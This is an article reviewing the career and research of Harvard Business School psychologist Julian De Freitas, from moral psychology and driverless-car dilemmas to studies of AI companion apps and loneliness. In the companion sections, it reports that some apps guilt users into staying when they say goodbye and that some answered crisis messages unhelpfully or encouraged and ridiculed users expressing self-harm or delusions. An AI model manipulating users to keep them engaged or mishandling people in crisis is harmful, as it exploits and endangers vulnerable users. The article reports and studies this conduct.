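# Julian De Freitas: from moral psychology to research on AI companions at Harvard Business School

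## Education, appointments and collaborators

Julian De Freitas is a South African psychologist at Harvard Business School who studies how people treat AI systems. Much of his recent work concerns AI companions, which are chatbot apps, such as Replika and Character.ai, built and sold for friendship, romance or emotional support. He is an associate professor of business administration in the school's Marketing Unit and directs its Ethical Intelligence Lab.

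AI companions differ from general assistants such as ChatGPT in the purpose for which companies sell them, but users often ignore the difference. Laine Perfas (2026), in *When lonely hearts turn to AI*, cites a finding that more than a quarter of American adults, and nearly 40 percent of those under 50, turn to chatbots for personal, emotional or social purposes. That figure includes people who use ChatGPT this way, as Boles (2026) makes clear in *Chatbot attachment issues*, so it is much too broad a measure of the market for companion apps, but it is a fair measure of how many people now have the kind of conversation with a machine that De Freitas studies.

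His background is in moral psychology, the experimental study of how people judge right and wrong, blame and character. In a typical experiment, the researcher gives participants a short story about someone's conduct, changes one detail between groups, and compares the verdicts. Consumer behavior, the branch of marketing research that studies how people choose, use and react to products, takes much of its method from psychology, including the short stories and the random assignment to groups. Business schools have long hired psychologists to study it. Carey Morewedge, listed under 2006 in the Harvard Department of Psychology's *Doctoral Alumni in Psychology*, went on to a chair in marketing at Boston University. De Freitas's background fits his research on companion apps more closely than usual, because many customers treat the app they pay for as somebody who can be kind to them or let them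 down. A researcher who wants to understand those customers needs to know how people judge character.

### Yale, Oxford and Harvard

De Freitas majored in cognitive science at Yale, in the class of 2013. As an undergraduate he researched perception, particularly how people pay attention to time, and moral intuitions, the quick judgments about right and wrong that people make before they can give reasons. The Yale Daily News described this work when he won a Rhodes scholarship, which pays for postgraduate study at Oxford. He was one of five winners from the Southern Africa-at-Large region. Yale students and graduates won nine Rhodes scholarships that year, a record for the university.

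The newspaper also listed "psychological vulnerabilities" among his research interests and mentioned that he had once worked night shifts in a psychiatric emergency room. A one-line summary in a student paper is weak evidence that he was already interested in the themes of his later studies of lonely and distressed chatbot users.

De Freitas planned to study experimental psychology at Oxford, with research on behavior and cognitive neuroscience, and he took a master's degree there, according to the Marketing Science Institute's booklet *Young Scholar Conference Biographies* (2025). He then earned a PhD in psychology at Harvard, which the Department of Psychology announced on 27 May 2021 in *Congratulations 2021 PhD graduates!* His early papers deal with moral judgment, common knowledge (a state in which each person knows a fact, knows that the others know it, and so on without end) and the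 ethics of driverless cars. Driverless cars are commercial products that raise moral questions, and he has continued to study products of this kind.

By 2022 De Freitas had written a teaching case for business students with Nicole Tempest Keller, *Replika AI: Monetizing a Chatbot*. A teaching case describes a real decision at an organization, which students read about beforehand and debate in class. OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of that November, so De Freitas had taken up companion apps by about the time most people first tried a capable chatbot. In 2023 he published a paper in *Nature Human Behaviour* with Stuti Agarwal, Bernd Schmitt and Nick Haslam on the psychological factors behind people's attitudes toward AI tools. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp, Uğuralp and colleagues, 2024), the first of his large studies of whether companion apps benefit their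 users, cites both works.

### Rank, lab and teaching

An MSI booklet that mentions another scholar's December 2025 appointment lists De Freitas as an assistant professor. A Greek news article gave him the same title on 31 July 2026. On 18 September 2026, Boles called him an associate professor in the *Harvard Gazette*, the university's news outlet. His promotion probably took effect in the first nine months of 2026, perhaps over the summer, though the Greek article may have used an outdated title.

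Both the booklet and the Harvard Gazette's *Got emotional wellness app?* (2025) use the name Ethical Intelligence Lab. Laine Perfas also uses "ethical intelligence researcher" as a job description, though ethical intelligence is not an established discipline. Judging by its director's publications, the lab studies both what people gain from AI products and what the makers of those products can do to their users, questions that other marketing scholars might keep separate.

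De Freitas teaches an elective called Creating Brand Value and a doctoral course on consumer behavior. He has also taught marketing in the required MBA curriculum and to executives. His advice to companies of the kind he criticizes in his research is much more favorable to AI than the headlines about his work suggest.

### The museum avatars

The clearest example of that advice is a project with Elie Ofek, the Malcolm P. McNair Professor of Marketing at the Business School. It began in conversations with marketing managers at the Harvard Art Museums, who wanted new ways to bring their collections to life. *Harvard Art Museums Explores the Future of Audience Engagement*, by AKOOL, which supplied the software, puts those collections at more than 250,000 objects. Admission had become free, but the museums still had to compete for attention, especially from younger people and people who do not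 think of themselves as museumgoers. The idea was to make a historical portrait talk. Orfanidou (2026), in *Μπορεί ένας πίνακας να μιλήσει;* ("Can a painting speak?"), identifies the sitter as Madame de Pompadour, the mistress of Louis XV, whom François Boucher painted around 1750.

De Freitas and Ofek explain their research design in the *D^3 Associates Spotlight Series*, in which the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard interviews researchers it funds. (The institute is now the Harvard Business School AI Institute, according to a notice on its page *Deep Learning Memory*.) They chose field experiments, testing the portrait in live museum campaigns and recording what the public does, whereas most earlier studies were done in the laboratory. They compare three versions: a still image, an avatar (an animated humanlike figure) that delivers a script and cannot respond, and an avatar that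 holds a conversation.

Each version adds something to the one before, so any gain from the still image to the scripted avatar comes from movement and voice, and any further gain from the conversational avatar comes from the exchange. If the conversational avatar does no better than the scripted one, the managers who doubt that customers need to talk to a brand at all have a point, and a video would be enough. De Freitas and Ofek take that doubt seriously and say they designed the comparison to examine it. They track engagement, visits and conversion (getting someone to take the step a campaign asks for).

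But a conversation also lasts longer than a script and can give each visitor the information they want. If the third version does best, the reason might therefore be better information rather than a feeling of closeness. The two researchers also examine psychological processes that could explain an effect: perceived intimacy, the wish for a relationship, and status (the sense of who ranks above whom), which is relevant because the avatar is a marquise. Measures like these can help separate the two explanations, but only imperfectly, because people who learn a lot from a conversation may also feel closer to whoever they talked to.

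Managers had a different worry, that an avatar composing its own replies on the organization's behalf might sound fake or say something the organization would never say. De Freitas and Ofek responded with content moderation, tone adjustments and strict alignment with the museums' values. They also wrote a teaching case about the dilemma, *Harvard Art Museums: When Art Meets Artificial Intelligence*, in which students consider whether the museums should use video avatars in a campaign to raise engagement and membership. According to AKOOL, the vendor, which has an interest in presenting the project as a success, the class has to think about donors, the museums' reputation and who gets to decide what an artwork should say. De Freitas discussed the case with John Connolly, the museums' director of marketing, on the Harvard podcast *Cold Call*. Orfanidou reported that, as of 31 July 2026, the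 museums had released neither the full campaign nor the animation on its own.

The broader advice from De Freitas and Ofek goes beyond the evidence, and they word it as a hope that companies will stop regarding AI as a cost-saving novelty and see it as a "relational tool" that can extend the bond between people and a brand. They argue that people treat today's chatbots much more like other human beings than like other technologies. In their view, a manager who thinks of a chatbot as a cheaper way to push out information will overlook this and miss a source of business value.

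The example they use to illustrate the claim is uncomfortable. Users of companion apps often say goodbye before they log off, and some apps reply in ways that make leaving harder, for instance by making the user feel guilty. De Freitas documented the practice in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025). These apps exploit the same social instinct that might lead someone who chats with a talking portrait to visit the museum. The museum project does nothing comparable. The museums are open about their use of AI, and a chat with Madame de Pompadour is not much of a relationship. But De Freitas and Ofek explain their safeguards as protection for their partners' brands, and mention none that would protect a visitor who became attached. A museum can probably do without such safeguards, but a company that took the phrase "relational tool" seriously and sold something people use every day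 would need them. De Freitas's other research is the best argument for this view.

### Co-authors

Stefano Puntoni is a professor of marketing at the Wharton School of the University of Pennsylvania, where he co-directs a program on humans and AI. He earned a first degree in statistics and economics at Padua and a doctorate in marketing at London Business School, then spent 17 years at the Rotterdam School of Management before moving to Wharton in 2022. He was publishing on consumers' resistance to automation by 2018, three years before De Freitas finished his PhD.

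Puntoni (2025) lists six papers with De Freitas in his December 2025 curriculum vitae. The earliest appeared in 2024, and the latest, the loneliness study, was then in press at the *Journal of Consumer Research*. All six are about AI, but only two concern companions and mental health. The others deal with generating ideas with AI, using humor to detect bias in AI systems, using AI that contradicts stereotypes to reduce prejudice, and, in an article by thirteen scholars, the ways AI constrains human experience.

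Zeliha Oğuz-Uğuralp and Ahmet Kaan Uğuralp, both of Marsdata Academic, have collaborated on the companion research throughout. They co-wrote the two companion papers with Puntoni, the study of manipulative goodbyes, and a 2024 paper about Replika users who felt that their companion had become someone else after the app's maker changed it. Noah Castelo, an associate professor at the University of Alberta who works on the psychology and marketing of AI, also co-wrote the 2024 paper and was among the thirteen.

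Early in his career, De Freitas worked with Steven Pinker, a Harvard psychologist who has written popular books on language, human nature and the decline of violence. They studied common knowledge, well before psychologists or marketing scholars studied companion chatbots.

More recently, De Freitas has collaborated on policy-oriented research with I. Glenn Cohen, a Harvard Law School professor who specializes in health law and bioethics. Their 2025 paper, *Unregulated Emotional Risks of AI Wellness Apps*, concerns apps that offer emotional support but don't count as medical products. The Harvard Gazette summarized its argument that users can become attached to these apps and dependent on them, and that regulators give them far too little scrutiny.

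## Moral judgment, shared knowledge and driverless cars

As a psychologist, De Freitas mainly studied what people think others are like deep down and what they think others know. He began doing research on machines while he was still a doctoral student. The bibliography *Julian De Freitas* lists three technical papers from 2020, on a simulated physical world and on artificial agents driven by curiosity to learn. Around the same time, he joined a public debate about the ethics of driverless cars, which brought him closer to studying consumers.

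### The good true self

People often distinguish what someone does from who that person is deep down. Psychologists call this essential part of a person the true self, and they study people's belief in it without assuming that it exists. De Freitas, George Newman and Joshua Knobe found that observers readily credit good conduct to the true self but hesitate to trace bad conduct to it. Observers would tend to say that a neglectful father who became devoted to his children had revealed his true self, but that a devoted father who became neglectful had lost touch with his. They judge what is good by their own standards, so two people who disagree about morality can see different true selves in the same man.

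De Freitas, Hagop Sarkissian and five colleagues then looked for people who might not believe that true selves are good. They tested misanthropes, who think badly of people in general, and participants from three interdependent cultures, where people tend to define themselves through their relationships. Even the misanthropes shared the belief. So did participants in all four cultures studied, a "surprising degree of cross-cultural similarity," according to the conclusion reproduced in AKBAN's *Weekend quote* (2017). The study covered only four cultures, but the result makes it hard to dismiss the belief as American optimism.

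In 2017, De Freitas, the Harvard psychologist Mina Cikara and others proposed essentialism as the explanation. Essentialism is the habit of thinking that a thing has a hidden, unchanging core that makes it what it is. Part of this explanation has good support. Across the eight studies in *Why Do People Believe in a "True Self"?*, participants described the true self much as people describe essences, for instance as unchangeable. When the researchers strengthened or weakened essentialist thinking about other subjects, belief in true selves shifted too. But Christy, who co-wrote those studies, cautioned in a review for Peer Community In, a public peer-review service, that they concern only the belief that true selves exist. They do not explain why people think the true self is good.

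A 2014 conference paper by De Freitas and colleagues, *The good ship Theseus*, approaches that question by looking at objects instead of people. The title refers to an old puzzle about whether a ship is still the same ship after its owners have replaced every plank, and the paper examines whether it matters if a change is for the better or the worse. If people favor good changes even when they judge a ship, a generous view of humanity cannot fully explain why they favor good changes when they judge people.

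In Cognition and Culture's *'True self' Journal Club*, an online discussion, a commentator named Umbres challenged the idea that people believe everyone has a good true self. Umbres pointed to anti-Semites in Nazi Germany, who thought Jews were law-abiding on the surface and evil underneath. The psychologists whose paper the club was discussing replied with then-unpublished data from De Freitas and Cikara. When participants focused on the true selves of people in another group, their attitudes toward that group became less negative. De Freitas and Cikara later wrote, in a passage relayed by the Association for Psychological Science, that people see neither their own group nor the other as "rotten to the core." This is encouraging evidence about ordinary prejudice, but it doesn't settle the Nazi case. The psychologists conceded that some groups may be so hated that people don't see their true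 selves as good.

Moral traits also matter when people decide whether someone is still the same person. In 2015, Nina Strohminger and Shaun Nichols found that friends and relatives of patients with diseases such as Alzheimer's were most likely to say that the patient's identity had changed when they saw a change in moral character. De Freitas later studied a similar reaction in users who felt that an updated chatbot had become someone else.

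### Common knowledge

His work with Steven Pinker examines what people need to know to coordinate, which means making choices that are arbitrary in themselves but work only if they match. Driving on the right is an example. A driver who knows the rule also needs to know that the oncoming driver knows it. He needs to know the same about her, and she needs to know that he does. If either driver doubts any of this, they can't be sure which side the other car will take.

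In principle, no finite number of assurances is enough to create common knowledge. In a classic illustration, two separated army divisions will win if they attack together and lose if either attacks alone. One general sends a message naming the hour, but he can't be sure that it arrived. The other general confirms, but he can't be sure that his confirmation arrived. They could exchange messages all week without reaching common knowledge, but they would reach it at once if they both saw a signal while in plain view of each other.

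Pinker's group had already shown that people behave accordingly. In *The psychology of coordination and common knowledge*, participants chose between working alone for a guaranteed profit and working together for a larger one that they would get only if their partner made the same choice. More of them chose to work together when a loudspeaker announced the payoffs to both partners than when a messenger told each of them separately. De Freitas joined this research through *Recursive Mentalizing and Common Knowledge in the Bystander Effect*, a 2016 paper with Thomas, DeScioli and colleagues, and a 2019 review, *Common knowledge, coordination, and strategic mentalizing in human social life*.

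Those experiments left open how people recognize common knowledge. People lose track of "she knows that he knows that she knows" after two or three layers, so they cannot be working through an infinite series of them. In *Recursive mentalizing and public salience in the perception of common knowledge*, De Freitas, Huang and Pinker (2026) proposed that people follow a few layers and otherwise rely on a sense that something is out in the open. The event must be public as well as noticeable. If the residents of an apartment building each peek through their drapes and see a vandal in the courtyard, they all know about him, but none of them knows that the others do.

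In the first study, 60 participants read three short stories about two characters, Edward and Sally. In one story, the characters had public information. For example, they were chatting in their shared garden when a car crashed in front of them. In another, they had asymmetrical information. Sally's roommate phoned to tell her that Edward had seen the crash, so Sally knew that he knew about it, but he didn't know that she did. In the third, they had reciprocal information, meaning that each knew that the other knew but kept it quiet. For instance, Sally saw Edward watching a confrontation on a train, and he noticed her looking but pretended not to. The researchers rotated the kinds of information across the stories.

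Participants then rated how certain they were that Edward held various beliefs, ranging from the belief that the crash had happened to one with six layers of knowledge about knowledge. After a public event, a perfectly logical reader would be as sure of the sixth layer as of the crash. Participants came fairly close, with an average certainty of 87.7 percent for the event and 76.2, 74.1 and 72.5 percent for two, four and six layers. They were much less certain about deep layers when the story did not justify them.

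To get closer to an infinite number of layers, De Freitas and colleagues wrote a sentence with 18 layers, which nobody could follow, and asked participants which of three commentators they agreed with. The first said that Edward and Sally both know, however many clauses anyone adds. The second said that they do not, and the third said there was no way to tell. After a public event, 63.3 percent of participants agreed with the first commentator, compared with 23.3 percent when the information was asymmetrical.

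The second study, with 57 participants, replaced the stories with animations, in case the convoluted sentences, rather than the states of mind, had confused people. Two security guards see a student spill coffee in a library. In the public version they stand in the open and see each other watching, while in the private version bookshelves hide them from each other. The researchers also included a reciprocal version and a deeper one, in which each guard learns from security footage that the other had spotted them watching. Endless layers were accepted by 89.5 percent of participants after the public event and 17.5 percent after the private one.

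The 17.5 percent were wrong, and the certainty ratings showed the same mistake. Participants rated layered beliefs at about 30 to 36 percent certainty when the guards did not know that anyone else had seen the spill. De Freitas and colleagues call this extrapolation and connect it with the "curse of knowledge," the assumption that everyone knows what you know. They suggest that such errors contribute to blunders like letting a secret slip and to larger failures like panic buying and bank runs, though the experiments did not test any of these.

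The commentator question is an indirect measure. A participant might back the first commentator because two people standing side by side obviously both know what happened, without inferring anything about layers. The ratings up to six layers are better evidence of whether participants made that inference. The samples were small, and the pattern describes groups better than individuals. In the first study, the researchers' model accounted for 90.5 percent of the variation among the average ratings, but only 30.5 percent across participants.

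De Freitas published this paper from the Marketing Unit, five years after his PhD, and his lab hosts the data. He evidently continued to do basic psychology after he moved to a business school, although the Harvard ethics protocol number begins with 16, which suggests that the project may date from his student years. The paper is also relevant to business, because a prominent advertisement for a new technology standard or online marketplace lets each viewer know that other people have seen it, which is a good reason to join something that is useless without other users.

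### The dispute over driverless dilemmas

Traffic depends on shared expectations of this kind, and a driverless car has to fit in with them. But in the late 2010s, much of the public discussion concerned a far rarer problem. In the trolley problem, a thought experiment from philosophy, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. Researchers at MIT adapted it for an online platform called the Moral Machine, where people around the world judged thirteen dilemmas about a driverless car that must stay on course or swerve. The researchers varied the age, fitness and social status of the potential victims. *Trolleys, crashes, and perception* notes that the researchers acknowledged their scenarios assumed a car that identifies people and predicts deaths with complete certainty.

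In *Why the "trolley problem" is the wrong way to think about AVs*, Anthony and De Freitas (2019) argued that preparing a car for an instant choice between two deaths would not make it safer, because they saw no evidence that human drivers ever face such a choice with no other option. They also thought a car was unlikely to work out a pedestrian's profession. Engineers teach cars to track everything around them and to slow down or swerve to avoid hitting anyone. Anthony and De Freitas added that publicity for the dilemmas might be making people distrust the technology. They allowed ethics a modest role, since engineers may teach a car to prioritize detecting a pedestrian over a parked car. Sam Anthony had a commercial reason to worry about public distrust, because he was a co-founder of Perceptive Automata, a company in the driverless-car business.

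*Doubting Driverless Dilemmas* (De Freitas, Anthony and colleagues, 2020), the academic version, concludes that such scenarios should not inform engineering or policy. According to Ludden, in *How Safe Are Driverless Cars?*, the paper also argues that drivers react before they can deliberate and that a trolley dilemma would be almost impossible to recognize as it happened. Cars that run on neural networks also learn from many examples of traffic, which leaves no obvious place to insert a rule about whom to spare. De Freitas had published a conference paper on blame in 2015. He and his colleagues would have legal scholars work out who is responsible for the accidents that remain.

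A year later, De Freitas, Censi and colleagues offered an alternative in *From driverless dilemmas to more practical commonsense tests for automated vehicles*. When people pass a driving test, examiners assume that common sense will cover whatever the test left out. The paper's authors argue that regulators should not assume this of a machine and should test its common sense as well as its grasp of the rules. A car that waited indefinitely behind a double-parked van because it would not cross a painted line would fail such a test, even though it was obeying the rules. *Inside Autonomous Vehicles' Driverless Dilemmas* lists the qualities they want, which form the acronym SPRUCE: safe, predictable, reasonable, uniform, comfortable and explainable.

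These qualities can conflict. Hard braking may be safe for a pedestrian but uncomfortable, or even dangerous, for the passengers and the driver behind. Somebody has to decide how much of one quality to give up for another, and the word "reasonable" does not settle that. The approach still requires moral choices, but it moves them from freak accidents to ordinary driving, where they are much more useful to study.

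Defenders of the dilemmas accept that the scenes are unrealistic. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues explain in *Crowdsourcing Moral Machines* that realistic crashes would make it hard to separate the effects of the many factors involved, a passage that Mind Matters (2020) quotes in a hostile commentary. Experimental psychologists, including De Freitas, simplify for the same reason. In *The Moral Psychology of AI and the Ethical Opt-Out*, members of the Moral Machine team make the more practical argument that people can refuse to use a machine whose ethics they reject, so even the best moral program would do no good if it deterred buyers.

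There is some evidence that potential buyers care about such dilemmas. In *Ethical dilemmas are really important to potential adopters of autonomous vehicles*, 1,006 participants divided 100 points among ten technical, legal and ethical challenges according to how important it was to overcome each one. The dilemma averaged 13.77 points, more than any other challenge but only modestly above the ten points that an even split would have given it. Earlier exposure to such dilemmas made no difference to the result, which counts against the idea that publicity had created the concern.

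The philosopher Geoff Keeling answered De Freitas directly in *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles* (2019). He wrote that complaining that trolley cases don't improve a car's software is like "criticising a hammer for being a bad screwdriver." The cases are meant to identify which features of an act matter morally. They can be useful without being realistic, just as the ideal gas law helps physicists understand real gases even though no real gas is ideal. Keeling imagines a motorcyclist skidding toward a crowd. If a driverless car brakes, the crowd will die, but if it rams the motorcyclist, he will die and the crowd will live. The car would have to kill him if avoiding harm were all that mattered, and Keeling thinks morality does not demand that.

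This works against anyone who believes that only harm matters, but De Freitas and his co-authors had made the weaker claim that avoiding harm is a driver's "main safety goal." Keeling also concedes a good deal. He agrees that cars could not follow the crash algorithms that some philosophers have derived from trolley cases, and instead defends using the cases to clarify values before engineers and others design the system. De Freitas therefore has the stronger argument about how to build and test a car, while Keeling has the stronger one about whether the dilemmas can teach anything about ethics.

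Later work has moved closer to engineering while still addressing ethics. In *Enter Technico*, Hölzer (2025) argues that a car in a crash scenario should by default brake rather than swerve, which would make most of the dilemmas moot. He also warns that a system that reduces total crashes could still shift danger from passengers to pedestrians, which raises the question of who bears the harm even without a trolley case. *Goodness behind a wheel* still uses experiments on moral judgment but sets them in realistic traffic simulations.

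The problems driverless cars have had on the road look more like failures of common sense than bad choices between victims. In 2026 the robotaxi company Waymo issued two recalls of about 3,800 vehicles each, CTech reported, one because its cars could drive into flooded roads and the other because they could enter closed construction zones on freeways. A test of the kind De Freitas and his colleagues proposed might have caught both problems if its designers had included those situations.

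### Why people resist AI

Whether people will accept a machine is also a marketing question, and De Freitas addressed it in general terms in the 2023 review with Agarwal, Schmitt and Haslam and in a *Harvard Business Review* article, "Why People Resist Embracing AI." In his account, people resist AI because they see it as opaque, emotionless, inflexible, autonomous and not human enough. The podcast *The Consumer Psychology of Adopting AI* summarizes these five perceptions.

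A driverless car can provoke most of these reactions. Its passengers may not understand why it braked, may doubt that it can handle an unusual street, and may dislike having no control over it. The 2021 proposal that cars be predictable and explainable already addressed some of these complaints. But they need different remedies, since an explanation will not reassure someone who objects to giving up control.

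De Freitas advises companies on how to ease such anxieties, which makes sense when the product is good for the customer. But some of the anxieties are justified. A passenger is right to distrust a car that might drive into a flood, and a company that reassured her without fixing the car would not be helping her. Similarly, making a chatbot seem warm removes the complaint that AI is emotionless, whether or not the warmth is good for the user.

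## Companion chatbots, loneliness and mental-health crises

In 2022, De Freitas began studying how the warmth offered by companion apps affects users, working with Puntoni, Uğuralp and Oğuz-Uğuralp. They first found that the apps often failed people in serious distress, and later that a short chat with a bot that responds in a caring way makes people feel less lonely, at least for a while.

### Messages from people in crisis

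In *Chatbots and Mental Health* (2024), De Freitas, Uğuralp and colleagues examined real conversations on two companion apps, tested how several apps responded to messages about a crisis, and ran an experiment on how consumers react to bad responses. They had written a first version by August 2022 and later published the paper in the *Journal of Consumer Psychology*.

They found mental-health crises in a "non-negligible minority" of the real conversations. A later review, *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?*, reports crisis messages, on topics including suicide and homicide, in 37 percent of 3,200 mental-health conversations with a chatbot called Cleverbot. That is probably a misreading. The same researchers' loneliness preprint uses 3,201 Cleverbot conversations on any subject, and users expressed loneliness in only about 5 percent of them. It is hard to believe that seven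 times as many raised a crisis. More likely, 37 percent is the share among conversations that touched on mental health, which would make the share of all conversations far smaller.

The researchers sent more than 1,000 crisis messages, some explicit and some less so, to five companion apps and classed more than half of the replies as unhelpful or risky. De Freitas told the Harvard Gazette that at least one app screened for the word "suicide" and offered a mental-health resource in response, but that the apps were not ready for a message like "I want to cut myself." The filter suggests that the company expected some users to be suicidal but made only a minimal effort to help them. De Freitas also said that apps had encouraged or ridiculed users who expressed delusions, harsh self-criticism or thoughts of self-harm.

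Consumers reacted badly to unhelpful and risky replies, which De Freitas and colleagues describe as a reputational risk for the companies. That risk gives a marketing department a reason to act, but it offers users little protection because companion chats are private. A bad reply does the company almost no harm unless the user or a relative makes it public.

Companies have since replaced the models behind their chatbots, so these results cannot describe today's apps. Later tests also found serious failures, but they covered other products and used other scoring systems, so progress cannot be measured. Scienceline (2026) describes a study of 29 chatbots, 24 of them intended for mental-health care. Researchers rated each one adequate, marginal or inadequate based on whether and how it intervened with a suicidal user. *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?*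 reports that 14 of the 29 (about 48 percent) never directed the user to emergency services. In *Mental health app crisis support assessment framework*, a test from June 2026, no AI mental-health app was rated "good" for crisis support, and the average score was 24.9 out of 65.

*AI chatbots and youth suicide risk*, a review from August 2026, reports that newer systems respond much better to explicit messages like "I want to end it." In some tests, most chatbots offered crisis resources even when a simulated teenager was indirect. But when the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, posed as a 13-year-old struggling with self-harm, it received harmful content 44 percent of the time. In *Between Help and Harm*, which compared how language models handle different kinds of crisis, every model gave the most harmful or inappropriate replies to messages about self-harm, followed by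 suicidal thoughts. Messages about both were among those that the apps in the 2022 study handled badly.

Simulated messages can show that a chatbot is unsafe, but not how many people it harms. De Freitas made this point about teenagers in Science News' *As teens in crisis turn to AI chatbots, simulated chats highlight risks*, asking whether the average teenager is at risk or whether the upsetting cases are extreme exceptions. The magazine noted that he advises on mental-health apps designed for companies. This gives him a commercial interest in the field, although his results are generally unfavorable to the industry.

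### Relief from loneliness

The loneliness research grew out of an interview with Replika's chief executive and her investors, who all suggested that people used the app because they were lonely and that it helped. The 2024 preprint of *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* contains two observational studies and four randomized experiments that test this idea. The researchers preregistered the experiments, meaning they filed their hypotheses and analysis plans before collecting the data.

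De Freitas and his colleagues first looked for loneliness in what users wrote. Cleverbot conversations that expressed loneliness lasted 33.9 minutes on average, compared with 17.9 for the rest. In the App Store, 19.5 percent of Replika's reviews mentioned loneliness, compared with 0.4 percent of ChatGPT's. Those Replika reviews gave the app an average of 4.73 stars, compared with 3.96 for its other reviews. This is weak evidence of a benefit, because disappointed users may delete an app without reviewing it and, as the researchers acknowledge, lonely people may simply give higher ratings.

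In the first experiment, in April 2023, they assigned online workers to spend 15 minutes on one of five activities. Some chatted with Jessie, a bot the researchers had built on an early OpenAI model. Before and after the activity, participants rated statements such as "I feel left out," which gave a loneliness score out of 100.

| Activity | Participants | Loneliness before | Loneliness after |
|---|---|---|---|
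| Chatting with Jessie | 54 | 33.5 | 26.8 |
| Chatting with Jessie, believing it was a person | 32 | 42.7 | 32.8 |
| Chatting with a person | 46 | 38.4 | 31.3 |
| Using YouTube | 37 | 31.9 | 28.8 |
| Doing nothing | 58 | 41.2 | 46.1 |

Jessie reduced loneliness about as much as a person did, with effect sizes of 0.25 and 0.24. Both are about a quarter of a standard deviation, the usual measure of how much participants differ from one another, and psychologists normally call effects of that size small. The person was a stranger from the same website, so the result doesn't show that a bot is as good as a friend. The evidence that Jessie works better than YouTube is also weak, because the YouTube group's loneliness fell by three points, a drop that only narrowly missed statistical significance.

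The groups were small because about half of the 601 people recruited failed a confusing question about the survey, and the researchers excluded them. The results held when the researchers put them back in. The group told that Jessie was human is harder to interpret. Only 37 percent of them believed it, and the researchers dropped the rest, so the people in that row of the table were not selected at random.

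Participants felt less lonely after talking to Jessie than they had expected to. If people in general make the same mistake, some who could use a little relief from loneliness will never try a companion app.

The researchers think companions reduce loneliness mainly by making people feel heard, meaning they feel that someone has received what they say with attention, empathy and respect. In May 2024 they assigned 1,381 people to one of three chatbots, all running on OpenAI's GPT-4 but with different instructions. The first was a warm companion, the second was an assistant that would discuss various topics without responding emotionally, and the third was a limited bot that could handle only grammar, arithmetic and unit conversion. Loneliness fell by 8.7 points with the companion and 2.1 with the assistant, and did not change significantly with the limited bot. Participants rated how heard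 they felt at 70.6 out of 100 with the companion, 24.9 with the assistant and 11.5 with the limited bot.

The researchers then used a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of a difference between groups is explained by another variable. Feeling heard accounted for about 6.1 points of the companion's advantage over the assistant, and the bot's perceived competence for much less. The preprint reports 2.7 points for competence in this comparison and 1.2 in the comparison with the limited bot, but these figures are probably swapped, because participants thought the limited bot far less competent than the assistant.

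This is good evidence that warmth caused the difference, because participants were randomly assigned to the warm bot. It is weaker evidence that feeling heard is the reason, because participants rated how heard and how lonely they felt right after the same chat, and a better mood may have improved both ratings. The published version of *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* shows that neither distraction nor talking about oneself is enough to explain the effect.

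They also worried that asking about loneliness before the chat had prompted people to report a change, so in the final experiment they asked 713 participants only afterward. Loneliness scores were 25.6 for those who talked to the companion and 36.9 for those who used the limited bot, an effect size of 0.40.

The researchers had instructed Jessie, a noncommercial chatbot, to be caring, and they caution that apps designed for other purposes may not bring the same relief. That matters because companies that sell AI companions have a reason to keep people talking, and some of their apps manipulate users who try to end a conversation.

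### Whether the relief lasts

In the week-long experiment in April 2024, 314 participants completed a 15-minute chat every day with a new version of Jessie that remembered earlier conversations. A control group of 362 only reported how lonely they felt each day. Across the week, the chat group's loneliness averaged 36.6 before a session and 30.7 after it, an effect size of 0.20. After chatting, they were also less lonely than the control group, and the difference was significant on four of the seven days.

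The chats did not necessarily make participants less lonely in general. Loneliness also fell over the week in the control group, by about 1.4 points a day, at least as steeply as in the chat group. The researchers suggest that the daily check-ins may have felt caring. A better test of lasting benefit is how lonely people felt just before a session, a day after their last chat. By then the relief seems to have worn off. The chat group's average of 36.6 looks no better than the control group's scores on the days reported in the preprint's main text: 37.1 on day two, 35.0 on day three and 33.1 on day five.

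In the preprint's abstract, De Freitas and colleagues wrote that a companion "consistently reduces loneliness over the course of a week." In the *Journal of Consumer Research*, they changed this to "momentary reductions in loneliness after use," which fits the data much better. The marketing scholar Erik Hermann, whom Schoenberger quotes, praises the paper as rigorous causal evidence of "momentary relief."

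A randomized trial looked for a longer effect of chatbots on loneliness and found none. UBC Psychology's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* reports that Ruo-Ning Li, Elizabeth Dunn and colleagues assigned 296 first-semester university students to one of three daily activities for two weeks: texting a student they did not know, chatting with a supportive bot called Sam, or writing a one-sentence journal entry. Only the students who texted a person were less lonely at the end, and chatting with Sam worked no better than journaling.

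The two sets of results are compatible because Li and colleagues compared loneliness before the trial with loneliness on day 15, while De Freitas and colleagues measured it minutes after a chat. Students were in a less negative mood after talking to Sam than after journaling, which resembles the brief lift that De Freitas found. But the trial limits how much feeling heard can explain, because Sam expressed more empathy than the human partners did and the students still ended up no less lonely. Li thinks they may also have needed the chance to support someone in return. Dunn cautions that students have plenty of people around them and that more isolated people, such as the elderly, might gain more from a bot. De Freitas did not single out isolated people either.

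Evidence over longer periods is correlational. In *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, Dunigan Folk and Dunn followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for 12 months. People who increased their social use of chatbots later reported more emotional isolation on a one-question measure. On a broader measure of social connection, Folk and Dunn found only that people who felt less connected later used chatbots more. They suspect that easy conversations with AI crowd out more rewarding ones with people, according to PsyPost's *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*, but they call their analysis exploratory and urge caution.

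Yutong Zhang and colleagues at Stanford surveyed more than 1,000 users of Character.AI and found that people who used it for companionship tended to report lower well-being, especially if they disclosed a lot about themselves. This is in some tension with the idea that being heard by a bot is good for people, but a survey cannot show whether disclosure harmed users or whether the unhappiest users had the most to disclose. Linthicum (2026) treats the net effect of companions as an open question in *AI Companions*, a Stanford report that draws on a study of Character.AI users.

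### The legal gap and the papers with Cohen

De Freitas then examined who should control these risks with Cohen, the health-law scholar. US law classifies health software largely by its intended use. The Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act exempts software meant to encourage a healthy lifestyle if it is unrelated to diagnosing or treating disease, as *Digital health tools and point solutions* explains. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) also leaves low-risk "general wellness" products alone, but warns that this does not establish that they are safe or effective. An app maker can therefore avoid review by promising to reduce stress without mentioning depression.

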